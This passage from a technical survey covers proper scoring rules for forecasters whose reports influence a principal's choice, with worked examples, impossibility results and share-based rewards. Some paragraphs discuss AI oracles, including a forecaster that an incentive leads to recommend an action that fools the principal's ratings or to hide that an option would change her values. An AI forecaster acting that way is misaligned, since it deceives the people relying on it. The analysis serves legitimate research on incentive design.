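| Quasi-strictly proper | The true table, and perhaps others that are right about the action taken | The forecast for the action taken |
| Observationally strictly proper | Tables that are right about the action taken; the true table may not be among them | The forecast for the action taken, but not the reasons for taking it |
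| Counterfactually proper | At least one is right about the actions ruled out | Nothing, without a further guarantee |

In the example, the Brier score with the max rule is observationally strictly proper, since every best report gives B its true 0.25. It is not counterfactually proper, since every best report understates A. The principal therefore gets an accurate forecast for B but takes the wrong action. In *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026) separately ask whether a score is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that the reports that maximise the forecaster's score also maximise the principal's utility. Incentive compatibility follows from strict properness but not from observational strict properness.

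Quasi-strict properness is a borderline case. Its definition allows the forecaster to lie about a rejected action without lowering its expected reward, and such a lie might still change which action the principal rejects. This can't happen when the principal follows the max rule and bases the reward on a single outcome. As explained below, the reward must then rise with the chance of success, so steering her to a worse action always lowers the forecaster's expected reward.

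### Why a fixed choice cannot secure the whole table

The max rule is *deterministic*, meaning each table leads to one definite action. Othman and Sandholm proved that no deterministic decision rule has a strictly proper scoring rule. The proof needs only two possible beliefs.

Suppose two tables, *P* and *P*′, both lead the principal to take A and agree about A, but disagree about other actions. A strictly proper rule would have to pay a forecaster that believes *P* more, on average, for reporting *P* than for reporting *P*′, and do the reverse for a forecaster that believes *P*′. But the principal takes A whichever table they report, and both forecasters hold the same beliefs about A. The expected reward for reporting *P* is therefore the same for both forecasters, as is the expected reward for reporting *P*′, so no rule can meet both requirements.

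Such a pair exists for every deterministic rule. Suppose there are two actions, and each one's reported chance of success can take one of three values, which makes nine possible tables. Each table leads to one of the two actions and gives it one of the three chances, so there are only six possible combinations of chosen action and reported chance. At least two of the nine tables must therefore lead to the same action and give it the same chance of success.

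The proof covers any reward formula, including one that depends on the whole table, so the principal can't avoid the limit by penalising rows that look suspicious. Chen and Kash derive the same limit using convex functions. In ordinary forecasting, strict properness requires the honest forecaster's expected reward to be a strictly convex function of its beliefs. Here those beliefs fill a whole table, and the expected reward can't vary with the row of an action that the principal is certain not to take. The function is therefore flat in some directions, so it can't be strictly convex.

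The result extends to some decision rules that use chance. No strictly proper reward exists if a rule gives an action no chance of being taken and the forecast for that action can change without affecting the other actions' chances. A strictly proper reward does exist for any rule that always gives every action some chance. The extension does not settle the cases in between.

With a deterministic rule, quasi-strict properness is the most a principal can get, and it is enough if she only needs to act once. In the example, the forecaster would report 0.5 for A and could report anything below 0.5 for B. The principal would learn that B is no better than A, but not whether the choice was close. If A became unavailable the next day, she could not use the row for B to judge whether B was worth trying.

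### Where the decision rule may switch

Under some deterministic rules, even quasi-strict properness is impossible. Suppose the reward depends only on the outcome and the reported chance of success for the action taken, and varies continuously with that report. Let *G*(*p*) again be what an honest forecaster expects to earn when the action taken has chance of success *p*.

Suppose a forecaster's beliefs lie on the border where the decision rule switches from A to B, with A's chance at *a* and B's at *b*. A tiny change in its report can then change which action the principal takes. Because the reward is continuous, the slight inaccuracy barely lowers the reward for either action, so the forecaster can choose to collect close to *G*(*a*) or close to *G*(*b*). If *G*(*a*) is larger, a forecaster whose beliefs fall just on B's side will shift its report to A's side, and the reverse holds if *G*(*b*)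 is larger. Forecasters near the border will all report honestly only if *G*(*a*) and *G*(*b*) are equal at every point on it.

Othman and Sandholm concluded that the rule may switch only where the two reported probabilities are equal. There is an exception under the definition that Chen and Kash corrected, because a convex function can take the same value on both sides of its lowest point. For example, the farthest-from-0.5 rule switches between an action at 30 percent and one at 70 percent, and the symmetric quadratic score pays the same for both. But a principal who prefers success to failure is unlikely to be indifferent between those two actions.

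A more useful exception is to let the reward depend on which action the principal takes, as Chen and Kash allow. Suppose B costs more than A, so she will take B only if its chance of success is at least 10 points higher. She then switches between them when, for example, A's chance is 50 percent and B's is 60 percent, and a single formula for both actions would fail there. She can fix this by adding a bonus when she takes A, set so that an honest forecast of 50 percent for A earns as much on average as one of 60 percent for B, and likewise for every other pair of forecasts where B is 10 points higher. For the asymmetric rule described below, the bonus is 0.2 when A succeeds plus a flat 0.01 whenever she takes A.

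Hurdles make this harder. Suppose B is the status quo, and the principal switches to A only if the forecaster gives it at least a 60 percent chance, whatever the forecast for B. The border between choosing A and choosing B now runs through every value of *b*, so an honest forecast for B must earn the same whether B succeeds 5 percent or 95 percent of the time. A flat payment does that. If it equals what an honest forecast of 60 percent for A would earn, the forecaster has no reason to push A over the hurdle or hold it below. But a flat payment also gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate about B, so the principal cannot rely on that forecast.

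### Why symmetric rules fail with the max rule

The max rule switches exactly where the reported probabilities are equal, so it passes the border test, but it imposes a further condition. For any *p* > *q* > 0, if the forecaster believes that A succeeds with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, an honest report leads to A and earns *G*(*p*). Reporting zero for A and the truth for B leads to B and earns *G*(*q*). *G*(*p*) must therefore be at least as large as *G*(*q*), or the forecaster would earn more by lying.

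This holds for every such pair, so *G* can never fall as the chance of success rises. *G* must also be strictly convex, because a quasi-strictly proper rule makes the forecaster strictly prefer to report the truth about the action taken. A strictly convex function that never falls must rise throughout, so an honest forecaster's expected score must be higher when the principal's best action is more likely to succeed.

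No symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper with the max rule. A symmetric rule scores success and failure alike, so an honest forecast of 75 percent earns the same as an honest forecast of 25 percent. Under the max rule, the first must earn more.

The result matters for AI oracles because a symmetric rule would require the principal only to observe which outcome occurred, not to say which outcomes she wants. Hudson stresses that this would avoid a famously hard part of AI alignment, which is writing down one's preferences over everything that might happen. Without such a rule, she need only say which outcome counts as success if there are two. If there are many, the reward has to reflect how much she values each of them, and errors in those values become errors in the forecaster's incentives. A principal with one forecaster, one observed outcome on which to base the reward and a fixed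 intention to take the best action can't obtain honest forecasts first and apply her values to them afterwards.

### An asymmetric rule that works

Othman and Sandholm also found a rule that does work with the max rule. If *f* is the reported chance of success for the action taken, the principal pays

- 1 − (1 − *f*)² if the action succeeds, and
- −*f*² if it fails.

This is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success. The bonus affects the forecaster's incentives here because the forecaster's report influences which action the principal takes, and therefore the chance of success.

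If the action's true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is

$$p\,(2f-f^2)-(1-p)\,f^2 \;=\; 2pf-f^2 \;=\; p^2-(f-p)^2.$$

An honest forecaster expects *p*². Lying about the action taken loses the square of the error, and steering the principal to a worse action replaces *p*² with a smaller square. Since a lie can have no other effect, honesty is a best report, and every best report is right about the action taken. In the example:

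| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | B | −0.06 |

The forecaster gained by understating A under the Brier score, but now loses three quarters of its expected reward by doing so. Overstating B is worse still, because the principal then tests the exaggerated figure. The rule can be read as a sale of shares in the principal's success, which the next section discusses.

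Plotting the forecaster's expected reward against *p*, A's chance of success, also shows how the two rules differ. B's chance is fixed at 0.25, the forecaster is honest, and the principal takes the better action. Under the Brier score, the expected reward stays at −0.19 until *p* passes 0.25, falls to −0.25 at *p* = 0.5, and then rises. A curve that is level and then falls isn't convex, so the tangent argument that shows honesty is optimal in ordinary forecasting no longer applies. Under the asymmetric rule, the expected reward stays at 0.0625 until *p* passes 0.25 and then rises as *p*², so the curve is convex.

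With a bonus of *c* added to the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects *p*² − (1 − *c*)*p*, which is lowest at *p* = (1 − *c*)/2. A bonus of one half moves the low point to 25 percent, which is enough for the example, but the charity with its three long shots would still receive dishonest advice. Only a bonus of at least 1 works for every set of beliefs. For the log score, no finite bonus is enough, because an honest forecaster's expected log score falls infinitely steeply as the chance of success rises from zero. Even a bonus of 5 leaves the low point at about 0.7 percent. A principal who pays by the log score must therefore either know that her options are not extreme long shots or change the formula more thoroughly.

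Any strictly convex *G* that rises with the chance of success also gives a quasi-strictly proper rule for the max rule, and Chen and Kash show how to build such rewards for a wide class of decision rules. Roughly, the principal must be able to rank her actions by a strictly convex function of their forecasts and take the one that ranks highest. If she wants to avoid an event, she can use the square of the probability that it does not happen. These rewards are also strictly proper in the ordinary sense once the action is fixed, so she can use them even when the forecast doesn't influence her choice.

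For more than two outcomes, Chen and Kash suppose that the principal assigns each outcome *o* a utility *u*(*o*). If *U* is the expected utility that the report implies for the action taken, she pays

$$2\,U\,u(o)-U^2.$$

An honest forecaster expects a score of *U*², so it does best when the principal takes the action with the highest expected utility, provided she sets the utility of the worst outcome at zero so that *U* is never negative. Chen and Kash class this rule as quasi-strictly proper, but with three or more outcomes it secures honesty only about the expected utility. Suppose the outcomes are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. A forecaster who is certain of the middle outcome loses nothing by reporting an even chance of the best and the worst, because the score depends on the report only through *U*, which is 0.5 in both cases.

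No other formula with continuous payments would close this gap. The principal's choice switches where two actions have the same expected utility, so honest forecasts for those actions must earn the same, however different their likely outcomes. Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the principal knows in advance that her actions' expected utilities differ by at least some minimum amount, which rules out beliefs under which two actions tie.

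### A wider impossibility

Othman and Sandholm's results concern a principal whose decision rule is known. Boeken and colleagues ask how much honesty an ordinary scoring rule can secure when the report could affect the action in any way. For example, a patient may choose a treatment after reading a prognosis without the scorer knowing how the patient decides, and a government may react to a forecast in ways it never announced.

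Their theorem starts from forecast-invariance, so each row of the table has one correct answer that doesn't depend on the report. The reward is an ordinary scoring rule applied to the row that comes to be tested. Write *V*(*f*, *p*) for the expected reward from reporting *f* when the truth is *p*, where each may be a distribution over any number of outcomes. The theorem applies if there are two distributions *p*₀ and *p*₁ and a false forecast *f* such that

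$$V(p_0,p_0)\;<\;V(f,p_1)\;<\;V(p_1,p_1).$$

The condition is that some outcomes are so hard to predict that an honest forecast of them earns less than a slightly wrong forecast of easier ones. Every strictly proper rule with continuous payments meets it, because honest forecasts can't all earn the same under such a rule. A scoring rule that meets it is not observationally proper across the whole class of deterministic ways of choosing an action. For at least one of them, every best report is wrong even about the action taken. The same is true across the class of random ways of choosing that always give every action some chance of being chosen.

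The proof uses a decision rule that chooses the action with the easier outcomes only if the report for it is the false forecast *f*, and chooses the harder action otherwise. An honest report therefore leads to the harder action. The forecaster can get the easier action chosen only by misreporting its forecast as *f*, and by the inequality above, this earns a higher reward than honesty.

That construction is artificial, but Boeken and colleagues give an example closer to how people decide. Let A and B succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, as before. The principal takes B only if B's reported chance is at least 40 percent and A's is at most 40 percent. Otherwise she takes A. She might do this if A is her usual course and B must meet a minimum standard. If the forecaster reports honestly, she takes A and the forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.25. If it reports 40 percent for both actions,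 she takes B and its expected score is −0.21, the highest available. Both reported probabilities are then false, whereas under the max rule the forecast for the action she took was accurate.

Adding chance to the decision does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose she chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin one time in three, and otherwise follows the same rule. The honest report now has an expected score of −0.24, while reporting 40 percent for both actions has a better expected score of −0.22. She takes action A, and so tests the lie about it, only one time in six, which is not often enough to deter the forecaster.

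The theorem is consistent with both the asymmetric rule and Chen and Kash's result on random choice. It rules out a single scoring rule that works for every way of choosing, but not one designed for a particular way. The asymmetric rule is an ordinary scoring rule that works with the max rule but can fail with other ways of choosing. If the principal takes B unless A's reported chance reaches 60 percent, an honest report in the example earns 0.0625, while inflating A from 50 to 60 percent earns 0.24. The theorem also covers only rewards computed from the tested row and its outcome. Chen and Kash prove that a strictly proper reward exists whenever every action has some chance of being taken, but the theorem doesn't cover their rewards because these also depend on the probability with which the principal took each action.

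A scoring rule is therefore safe only when paired with a known decision rule. If the principal pays by a formula built for the max rule but applies a hurdle, favours her usual course or lets a committee overrule her, the forecaster's incentives change.

### What each remedy gives up

The impossibility results rest on premises that a principal can drop, and the known remedies differ in which one they drop. The asymmetric rule gives up symmetry, as do Oesterheld and Conitzer's schemes, which give the forecaster a stake in the result. The principal is still free to take the best action, but she has to express her preferences as numbers.

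In the scheme proposed by Chen and colleagues, the principal chooses at random, giving every action some chance, and weights the score more heavily when the chosen action was unlikely. This can secure honest forecasts for every action, since she might test any of them, but she must sometimes take an action she believes is bad. Hudson doubts that human decision-makers could commit to that when the action is bad enough.

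Boeken and colleagues drop the assumption that the chosen action is tried only once. If the principal can try it several times after one report, she can estimate how predictable its outcomes were and penalize the forecaster only for avoidable error. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering her toward an action whose outcomes are easy to predict, but it loses nothing either.

Hudson uses two or more forecasters instead of one, and each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores. An action whose outcome is easier to predict raises the forecaster's own score and that average equally, so no forecaster gains by steering the principal towards it. The principal can keep a symmetric rule and still take the action she likes best, but Hudson's main results assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

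## Giving the forecaster a share in the outcome

The asymmetric rule works because it pays the forecaster more, on average, when the principal does better. Oesterheld and Conitzer build a general theory on this idea for a forecaster that recommends one action and predicts only its result. A recommendation is honest if no other action has a higher expected utility for the principal, given the forecaster's beliefs. A reward is proper if an honest recommendation with an honest prediction always maximizes the forecaster's expected reward.

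The simplest proper reward is a fixed share of the principal's utility. A *share* pays the forecaster a set amount, say $1, for each unit of utility the principal obtains. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. In the running example, A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, so a forecaster with one share expects $0.50 from recommending A and $0.25 from recommending B, and it recommends A. A hundredth of a share ranks the actions in the same order, so the principal can keep the payments small as long as the forecaster has no other interest in the decision. Chen and colleagues suggest that their energy company could similarly offer an adviser a percentage of the profit and ask where to invest.

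A fixed share also works even when the principal doesn't decide as she said she would. Boeken and colleagues point out that the forecaster's expected reward equals the principal's expected utility (or a fixed fraction of it) however she turns forecasts into actions, even if she partly randomises. In the earlier case where she took B unless A's reported chance reached 60 percent, a forecaster with a share would still inflate A's chance, but the lie would double the principal's chance of success.

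A fixed share doesn't reward accurate predictions. The forecaster can say that A is certain to succeed or that it is unlikely to, and expect the same payment. The principal learns that A is her best option but not how good it is, which she may need to know to plan her next steps.

Sometimes she can pay for a recommendation whether or not she follows it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a reward equal to what the recommended action would be worth in the state of the world she later observes. If the question is whether to carry an umbrella, she can tell from the weather what the advice was worth, even if she ignored it. This works only if her action doesn't affect the state. The energy company can't use this reward, because it never learns what the other investment would have earned.

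### Selling shares at a rising price

To learn the expected utility as well, the principal can sell shares instead of giving them away. Suppose the forecaster can buy any fraction of a share, and the price per share starts at zero and always equals the amount it already holds. If it thinks a share is worth 0.5, it buys until the price reaches 0.5, ending up with half a share for a total of 0.125. The principal can read the forecaster's estimate from the amount it bought.

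As a scoring rule, the forecaster simply reports the expected utility *m* of the action it recommends, and the principal makes the purchases on its behalf. If *y* is the utility she then obtains, she pays

$$m\,y-\frac{m^2}{2}.$$

The first term is the payout on *m* shares and the second is their price. If the recommended action's true expected utility is *μ*, the forecaster expects

$$m\mu-\frac{m^2}{2}=\frac{\mu^2}{2}-\frac{(m-\mu)^2}{2}.$$

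An honest report earns half the square of the expected utility, so the forecaster wants to recommend the action with the highest one.

| Recommendation | Reported expected utility | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| A | 0.7 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |

A forecaster that exaggerates A to 0.7 buys an extra fifth of a share at an average price of 0.6, when a share is worth only 0.5. One that recommends B and claims it is as good as A overpays so much that it expects to earn nothing.

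The asymmetric rule in the preceding section works the same way but gives the forecaster twice as many shares. It pays 2*fy* − *f*², where *f* is the reported chance of success. The forecaster therefore gets 2*f* shares for a total price of *f*², and its expected rewards of 0.25 for A and 0.0625 for B are double those in the table.

The forecaster can lose money under either rule. If it honestly recommends A and A fails, it owes 0.125. When utilities run from 0 to 1, the largest possible loss under the rule *my* − *m*²/2 is 0.5, so a flat fee of 0.5 ensures that the forecaster never has to pay. The fee doesn't affect its incentives, because it receives the fee whatever it reports.

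The price list must be the same for every action. Suppose the principal, hoping to hear more about B, sold shares in B at a tenth of the usual price. The forecaster would buy 2.5 of them before the price reached 0.25, expect a profit of about 0.31, and recommend B.

### The general form

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from edge cases in which the expected utility is as high or as low as it can be, every proper reward is a sale of shares. The principal picks a schedule that gives *q*(*m*) shares for a total price *c*(*m*) and pays

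$$q(m)\,y-c(m).$$

Let *G*(*μ*) again be what an honest forecaster expects to earn, now as a function of expected utility. The same reward is then

$$G(m)+G'(m)\,(y-m),$$

where *G* is convex and never falls, and its slope *G*′(*m*) is the number of shares. This is the formula for ordinary proper scoring rules with utility in place of the event, plus the requirement that *G* never falls. For the rule in the table, *G*(*m*) = *m*²/2.

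The payment has to be a linear function of the principal's utility, or the forecaster will care about how spread out the outcomes are. Suppose one action gives the principal a utility of 0.5 for certain, while another gives her 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. A forecaster paid a fixed share of her utility would prefer the first action, but one paid a bonus only if her utility reaches 0.9 would prefer the second, because the first can never earn the bonus. If only two outcomes are possible, any payment meets the condition, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points.

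The slope can't be negative, because a forecaster with a negative number of shares would profit from the principal's failure and recommend her worst option. It must be positive for the forecaster to strictly prefer recommending the best action. The simple rule *my* − *m*²/2 breaks this condition if utilities can fall below zero. Suppose the best option has an expected utility of −0.3. An honest report would give the forecaster −0.3 shares, so it would do better by recommending something worse. The principal can avoid this by setting the worst outcome at zero, or by choosing a schedule under which the number of shares is always positive. For example, if she sells e^*m* shares, the matching reward is e^*m*(1 + *y* − *m*), which is proper however low her utilities go.

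Finally, *G* must be convex, which means that the number of shares must not fall as the report rises. Othman and Sandholm had already described the smooth rules for two outcomes. Their conditions are that the forecaster is paid more for success than for failure and is charged the reported value for each small increase in shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that Othman and Sandholm seem to have overlooked the convexity requirement. A principal who sold 2 − *m* shares, with a matching charge, would meet the two stated conditions, but an honest report would give her forecaster the lowest expected reward.

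A price that falls with quantity causes a similar problem. Suppose the price of each additional fraction of a share falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecaster buys up to a whole share. The forecaster will buy the whole share if it thinks a share is worth more than 0.5, and otherwise it will buy nothing. The principal learns only whether the forecaster's estimate is above or below 0.5.

These conditions follow from the theorem of Frongillo and Kash that covers both scoring rules and auctions. With a single buyer, the theorem requires the buyer's expected gain to be a convex function of how much it values the good, with a slope equal to the quantity it receives. A forecaster under a proper reward is such a buyer. The good is a stake in the principal's project, and the forecaster's private information is the value of a share.

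Within these limits the principal can choose any schedule. If she only wants to know whether the recommended action's expected utility is above a threshold such as 0.6, she can give the forecaster one free share and offer a second at a price of 0.6. The forecaster will buy the second share only if it expects a utility above 0.6. If she wants precision around a particular value, she can make the number of shares rise steeply there, so that the forecaster loses more from a small misreport.

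### Evidence that the principal keeps to herself

The principal may be unable or unwilling to tell the forecaster everything she knows before it reports. In the full model of Oesterheld and Conitzer, she observes some evidence privately before acting, and the forecaster submits a separate recommendation for each thing she might observe.

Suppose the energy company will soon learn whether its bank will grant a loan, and it wants to keep the answer private. The forecaster states how likely the loan is, which investment the company should make with and without it, and how much utility to expect in each case. The company then sells two kinds of share, one that pays only if the bank grants the loan and one that pays only if it doesn't. Economists call these Arrow-Debreu securities. If the forecaster gives the loan a probability of 0.6 and expects a utility of 0.5 in that case, it values a share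 of the first kind at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and buys until the price reaches that level.

An ordinary scoring rule can elicit the 0.6, because the forecaster's reports don't affect whether the bank lends. The company divides 0.3 by 0.6 to recover the expected utility of 0.5. Once it hears from the bank, it follows the recommendation for that case. The conditions on the reward still apply. In particular, the forecaster must not hold a negative number of shares for any piece of evidence, or it would have a reason to give bad advice for that case.

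### Why shares reveal only expected utility

With two outcomes, the expected utility determines the probability of success, so a principal who sells shares learns the full forecast for the action she takes. With three or more outcomes, she might also want to know the chance of a particular outcome, or how spread out the outcomes are. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no proper reward gives the forecaster a strict incentive to reveal either.

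They show the difficulty with a quadratic score, equal to one minus Brier's original sum, applied to the prediction for the recommended action. Suppose the best action leads to one of *k* outcomes, all equally likely. An honest prediction gives each a probability of 1/*k* and scores 1/*k*. Another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome, and an honest prediction of that scores 1. If *k* is ten, the forecaster's expected score is ten times as high when it recommends the bad action.

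If the reward has to work for every possible belief, the principal can't combine enough shares to secure the recommendation with a small accuracy score to secure the prediction. The first half of the proof is the point from the last section that honest reports about two actions with the same expected utility must earn the same, however different the actions' outcomes are.

The second half of the proof shows that the forecaster can then misdescribe the outcomes without earning less. Suppose the outcomes are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and the forecaster is certain of the middle one but considers reporting that all three are equally likely. That false report describes a mixture: with probability 1/3 the middle outcome is certain, and with probability 2/3 there is an even chance of the best and the worst. The mixture and both of its parts have an expected utility of 0.5, so honest reports of these distributions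 all earn the same amount, say *V*. A forecaster who truly faces three equally likely outcomes therefore expects *V* from saying so, and this *V* is a weighted average of what the same report would earn in the two parts of the mixture. The report can't earn more than *V* in either part, because an honest report earns *V* there and no report earns more than an honest one. Since neither amount exceeds *V* and their average is *V*, both must equal *V*. The forecaster who is certain of the middle outcome therefore earns *V* whether it says so or reports that all three are equally likely.

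The argument works for any two distributions with the same expected utility, as long as the false report doesn't rule out anything the forecaster considers possible. To deter reports that do, the principal can add a fine that the forecaster pays if an outcome occurs after it gave that outcome zero probability. An honest forecaster never expects to pay the fine, so the reward stays proper, and the principal can then believe the forecaster when it calls something impossible. She still can't deter other false reports that have the same expected utility as the honest one.

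A company that pays in shares therefore can't find out how likely an investment is to bankrupt it. If bankruptcy has a low enough utility, the forecaster will take the risk into account in its recommendation. But it has no incentive to report how much of the expected utility depends on avoiding bankruptcy. Hudson considers this a drawback of rewarding the forecaster with a stake, since the probabilities can be valuable in themselves.

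### Principals who do not maximise expected utility

Chen and colleagues ask, more generally, which preferences allow a principal to obtain honest recommendations at all. They let her rank *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, in any consistent way. They find that a suitable reward exists if and only if some convex function on lotteries, with a tangent at every point, gives a higher number to whichever of two lotteries she strictly prefers.

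Given such a function, she can build a proper scoring rule from it in the usual way and apply it to the prediction for the recommended action. An honest forecaster expects to earn the function's value at the lottery it recommends, so it recommends the one she likes best. The forecaster doesn't need to know her preferences, because the reward formula contains them. The condition is also necessary, because the most a forecaster can expect to earn is a convex function of the lottery, as in ordinary forecasting. If no convex function fits her ranking, the forecaster will sometimes expect to earn at least as much by recommending the lottery she likes less.

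Expected utility passes the test because it is linear in the probabilities, and a linear function is convex. This holds even if the principal is averse to risk in money, as long as her utilities reflect that aversion and the shares pay in utility. A principal who ranks projects by expected profit minus a penalty for variance also passes. The variance of a mixture of two lotteries is never below the average of their variances, so subtracting the variance keeps the function convex.

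The principals who fail the test are those who would rather randomise than choose. For example, a hospital director with one kidney and two equally needy patients may strictly prefer an even lottery to picking either patient, because she thinks it fairer. A convex function never gives a mixture a higher value than the better of its parts, so no scoring rule can make a forecaster recommend the lottery. Convexity also means that a principal who passes the test never needs to randomise, since one of her individual actions is always at least as good as any mixture of them.

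If the convex function has no straight stretches, the same scoring rule also makes the forecaster report the full distribution honestly. Chen and colleagues left open which preferences allow this. Oesterheld and Conitzer's result implies that the preferences of a principal who maximises expected utility over three or more outcomes do not. Any convex function that fits her ranking gives the same value to all lotteries with the same expected utility (again leaving aside the extremes), so it is flat in some directions, and the forecaster can misreport in those directions without lowering its expected score.

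### A small bonus for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues nevertheless obtain the full distribution for the action taken, by adding a small accuracy score to a fixed share. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and so does a strictly proper score *S*. The principal pays

$$y+w\,S,$$

where *w* is the weight on accuracy. They prove that if she knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than *w*, the forecaster does best by getting her to take the best action and predicting its outcome correctly.

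In the running example, take *S* to be the Brier score plus one. Honest forecasts then earn an average accuracy score of 0.75 for A and about 0.81 for B, because B is easier to predict. With a weight of 0.2, which is below the gap of 0.25 between the two actions, the forecaster expects

- 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 if the principal takes A, and
- 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41 if she takes B.

The share has the larger effect on the forecaster's pay, so the forecaster leads her to A. B pays the forecaster more only when the weight exceeds 4, because its small advantage in accuracy then outweighs its lower chance of success.

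With only two outcomes, the principal doesn't need to know the gap. A weight of 1 on accuracy gives the asymmetric rule plus a constant, and that rule works for every set of beliefs. Any smaller positive weight works too. The assumption about the gap matters when there are more than two outcomes, because expected utility no longer determines the distribution. Suppose the outcomes are worth 0, 0.48 and 1. A risky action gives an even chance of the best and the worst, so its expected utility is 0.5. A safe action always leads to the middle outcome. If accuracy is again measured by the quadratic score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the risky action earns an average accuracy score of 0.75 and the safe one earns 1. With a weight of 0.2, the forecaster expects 0.65 from the risky action and 0.68 from the safe one, so it recommends the safe one, which is worse for the principal.

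The weight was ten times the gap of 0.02. She could reduce the weight, but for any positive weight, the recommendation would fail again if the value of the middle outcome were close enough to 0.5. The bonus is consistent with the theorem of Oesterheld and Conitzer because they require the reward to work for every possible belief, including beliefs under which two actions tie or nearly tie. Their proof compares actions that differ very slightly in value. Boeken and colleagues assume that such near-ties never occur.

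Oesterheld and Conitzer also note that their proof relies on the reward being a single number. If a forecaster cared about the principal's utility first and used accuracy only to break ties, the principal could get both an honest recommendation and an honest distribution. When the principal knows the gap, an accuracy bonus smaller than the gap has the same effect, because the bonus can never outweigh a difference in utility.

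Boeken and colleagues have in mind choices about a single high-risk, high-reward action, such as a dangerous operation or a bold marketing campaign, where the two options are unlikely to be almost equally good. For long lists of options, the assumption that the principal knows how far apart they are soon becomes useless. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and there are 101 actions, at least two must lie within 0.01 of each other, so the weight on accuracy would have to be less than 0.01. A company choosing a budget to the nearest thousand dollars could give almost no reward for accuracy. It is also somewhat odd to assume that a principal who consults a forecaster because she doesn't know what her actions are worth knows how far apart their values are.

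A mistake about the gap does limited damage, though. The accuracy score varies by at most 1, so the forecaster can gain at most *w* from recommending a more predictable action, and it never recommends one that is worse for the principal by more than *w*. In the example with three outcomes, she lost 0.02 of expected utility and could not have lost more than 0.2 under any set of beliefs. A principal who badly wants the full distribution can set *w* to the most expected utility she is willing to give up for it.

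### Must the principal write down her values?

All these rewards depend on the principal's utility. Hudson objects that the principal would have to specify it, which is often difficult outside simple environments. The objection is serious for AI, because a principal who could write down how much she values every possible outcome could train a system to pursue those values directly, and would have much less use for a forecaster. Hudson's scheme of competing forecasters allows a symmetric score, which doesn't require her to specify her utility.

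Oesterheld disagrees that shares require the principal to state her utility for every possible outcome. The reward formula uses only the utility of the outcome that occurred, which she can supply after seeing it. A family could ask an AI where to go on holiday, take its advice, and rate the holiday when they get home, without ever rating the alternatives. The AI has to predict their rating, but prediction is what they are using it for. The family could also make the decision themselves by asking for a forecast for each destination, choosing the one they like best, and later paying for that forecast according to their rating of the holiday.

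Under Hudson's alternative, the principal never rates an outcome, but she has to compare whole probability distributions, which are enormous in realistic decisions. Oesterheld suspects that people do this less reliably than they judge one concrete outcome, and worries that a forecaster whose success depends on how people judge distributions has an incentive to find actions whose distributions merely look good. This concern can't settle the matter in favour of shares, because a principal who makes the decision herself has to compare distributions under either scheme.

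Rating a single outcome also works when the ratings are fairly inaccurate. Because the reward is linear in the utility, random mistakes that average out to zero don't change the forecaster's expected reward. If the principal always rates outcomes 0.1 too high, the forecaster will report expected utilities that are 0.1 too high, but it will still recommend the best action. Errors can change the recommendation only if they favour some actions over others.

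Hudson's further argument concerns errors of this kind. An outcome can change what the principal values, or her ability to report it honestly. Suppose there is a third action, C, which never succeeds but has a 90 percent chance of convincing her that it succeeded. Under the rule *my* − *m*²/2, the forecaster expects 0.125 from recommending A and 0.405 from recommending C, so it recommends C and reports an expected utility of 0.9. If the situation came up repeatedly, the forecast would match her own records.

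Competing forecasters would not fully protect her from C either. If she scores them against the same records, their honest forecast for C is a 90 percent chance of recorded success, and she would choose it herself. Both approaches need observations she can trust. The two approaches differ more when an action changes her values but leaves the records accurate. If an action would leave her addicted to something and perfectly content, a forecaster with no stake in the choice can tell her so, and she can reject the action by her present standards. A forecaster with shares in her later ratings would gain from her contentment. Even if she insisted on choosing for herself from a table of forecasts, it would have a reason to leave out the addiction, and a reward that depends only on utility would not penalise the omission.

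She could protect the ratings by fixing the criteria before she acts, or by appointing judges whom the outcome can't affect. But fixed criteria have to cover outcomes she hasn't seen yet, so she would still have to do much of the work of specifying her values, and judges need to know what those values are. The need for this protection depends on the decision. A bad holiday is unlikely to corrupt the family's opinion of it, so they can safely rate it afterwards. The risk is greater when the options include actions that would change the principal herself, or give someone else control over what she sees.

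## Random choice and repeated trials

A forecaster can understate how well action A would do without being caught, because a principal who then takes B never finds out how A would have done. One remedy is for the principal to leave some chance that she takes A anyway. Chen and colleagues compare her to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded than others, students will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and giving more weight to the less likely ones, so that a student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

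### Dividing by the chance of the test

The principal turns the reported table *F* into a lottery over her actions, in which action *a* has probability *D*ₐ(*F*). She draws an action, takes it, scores its row with an ordinary strictly proper rule *S*, and divides the score by the probability that the action had in the lottery. The forecaster then expects

$$\sum_a D_a(F)\,\frac{p_a\,S(f_a,1)+(1-p_a)\,S(f_a,0)}{D_a(F)}$$

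$$=\;\sum_a \bigl[\,p_a\,S(f_a,1)+(1-p_a)\,S(f_a,0)\,\bigr].$$

The second line is what the forecaster would earn if the principal could test every action and score each row separately. The lottery does not appear in that line, so the forecaster can't gain by changing the lottery and does best by reporting every row truthfully. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting.

In the running example, A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. Suppose the principal takes whichever action looks better 90 percent of the time and the other one 10 percent of the time. An honest forecaster paid by the Brier score then faces these payments:

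| Action drawn | Chance | If it succeeds | If it fails | Contribution to expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.25 |
| B | 10% | −5.63 | −0.63 | −0.1875 |

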